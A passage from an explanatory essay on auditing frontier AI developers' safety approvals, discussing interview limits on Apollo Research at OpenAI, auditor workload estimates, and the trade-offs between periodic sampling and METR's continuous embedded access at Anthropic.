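Restrictions on interviews could harm an audit of approvals more than restrictions on technical data, because much dissent never reaches the log and the auditor has to ask people about it. Apollo Research, which started a four-month project with six people at OpenAI in November 2026, cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access that Altman had promised. Under such terms, an auditor could learn from an interview that a manager had overruled a safety team, but be able to tell readers only that something was missing.

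Finally, few people are qualified to do this work. If a major approval takes 30 hours to review, an exception two hours and an access approval 15 minutes, the reading in the hypothetical audit takes about 625 hours. Tracing and re-performance might add 275. Four experts would need five to six weeks to audit one company, not counting any follow-up. The same experts are also needed to test models and investigate incidents. Brundage and colleagues call for an accreditation scheme to help add auditors quickly without lowering standards. Meanwhile, people with general audit experience could trace jobs and check conditions so that the specialists can assess the evidence.

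### Periodic samples or continuous access

An annual audit may come too late. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. If an auditor reads a year's approvals at the end of the year, the average decision will be six months old, and the industry will have released one or two more major models since. Findings about governance may still hold, but a finding that a particular model's safeguards were inadequate may be of little use once customers have switched to the next model.

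A short review can also miss important events that happen before or after the period it covers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and the assessment covered the month from 16 February to 16 March. The four incidents at Anthropic took place in January and from April onwards, so no review limited to that month's events could have included them. METR might have missed them even with a longer review period, because it was studying the risks from AI agents inside the companies rather than auditing test environments.

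Anthropic began giving METR continuous access in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, some of which could help attackers or competitors. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction.

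Like auditors at the higher assurance levels, people with this kind of access can read an approval before they know how it will turn out. They can also talk to the approver while the reasons are fresh, and track any condition of the approval until staff meet it.

Six people still can't follow everything. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of documents. His company sells security services, but the figures support his point, since the 20,000 access approvals alone amount to about 80 every working day.

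Embedded evaluators also tend to investigate whatever looks most worrying. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it cannot produce an error rate, and outsiders cannot tell whether a month with few reported faults means that the company did well or that the evaluators were looking elsewhere. A periodic sample uses a fixed method, so others can repeat it and compare results between companies. METR's review of four developers over the same month had that advantage.

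Brundage and colleagues recommend combining the two. They would examine slow-changing matters such as governance in depth at intervals, review major releases and serious incidents when they happen, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, so that the conclusion lapses automatically when an assumption stops being true. For instance, a finding about the hypothetical developer's exceptions would lapse when the company replaced the software that staff use to renew them.

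Embedded evaluators could review each of the 12 major approvals as it happens and also draw five exceptions at random every month. By the end of the year they would have the same 60 files as the annual audit, and the developer would have had far less opportunity to tidy them. Five files are weak evidence about any one month, so the evaluators should not read much into a single bad result. An outside team could grade some of the 60 again without seeing the first grades, to check whether the evaluators had become too lenient. The developer should not choose that team. Reuters reports that experts are already concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI selecting their own reviewers.
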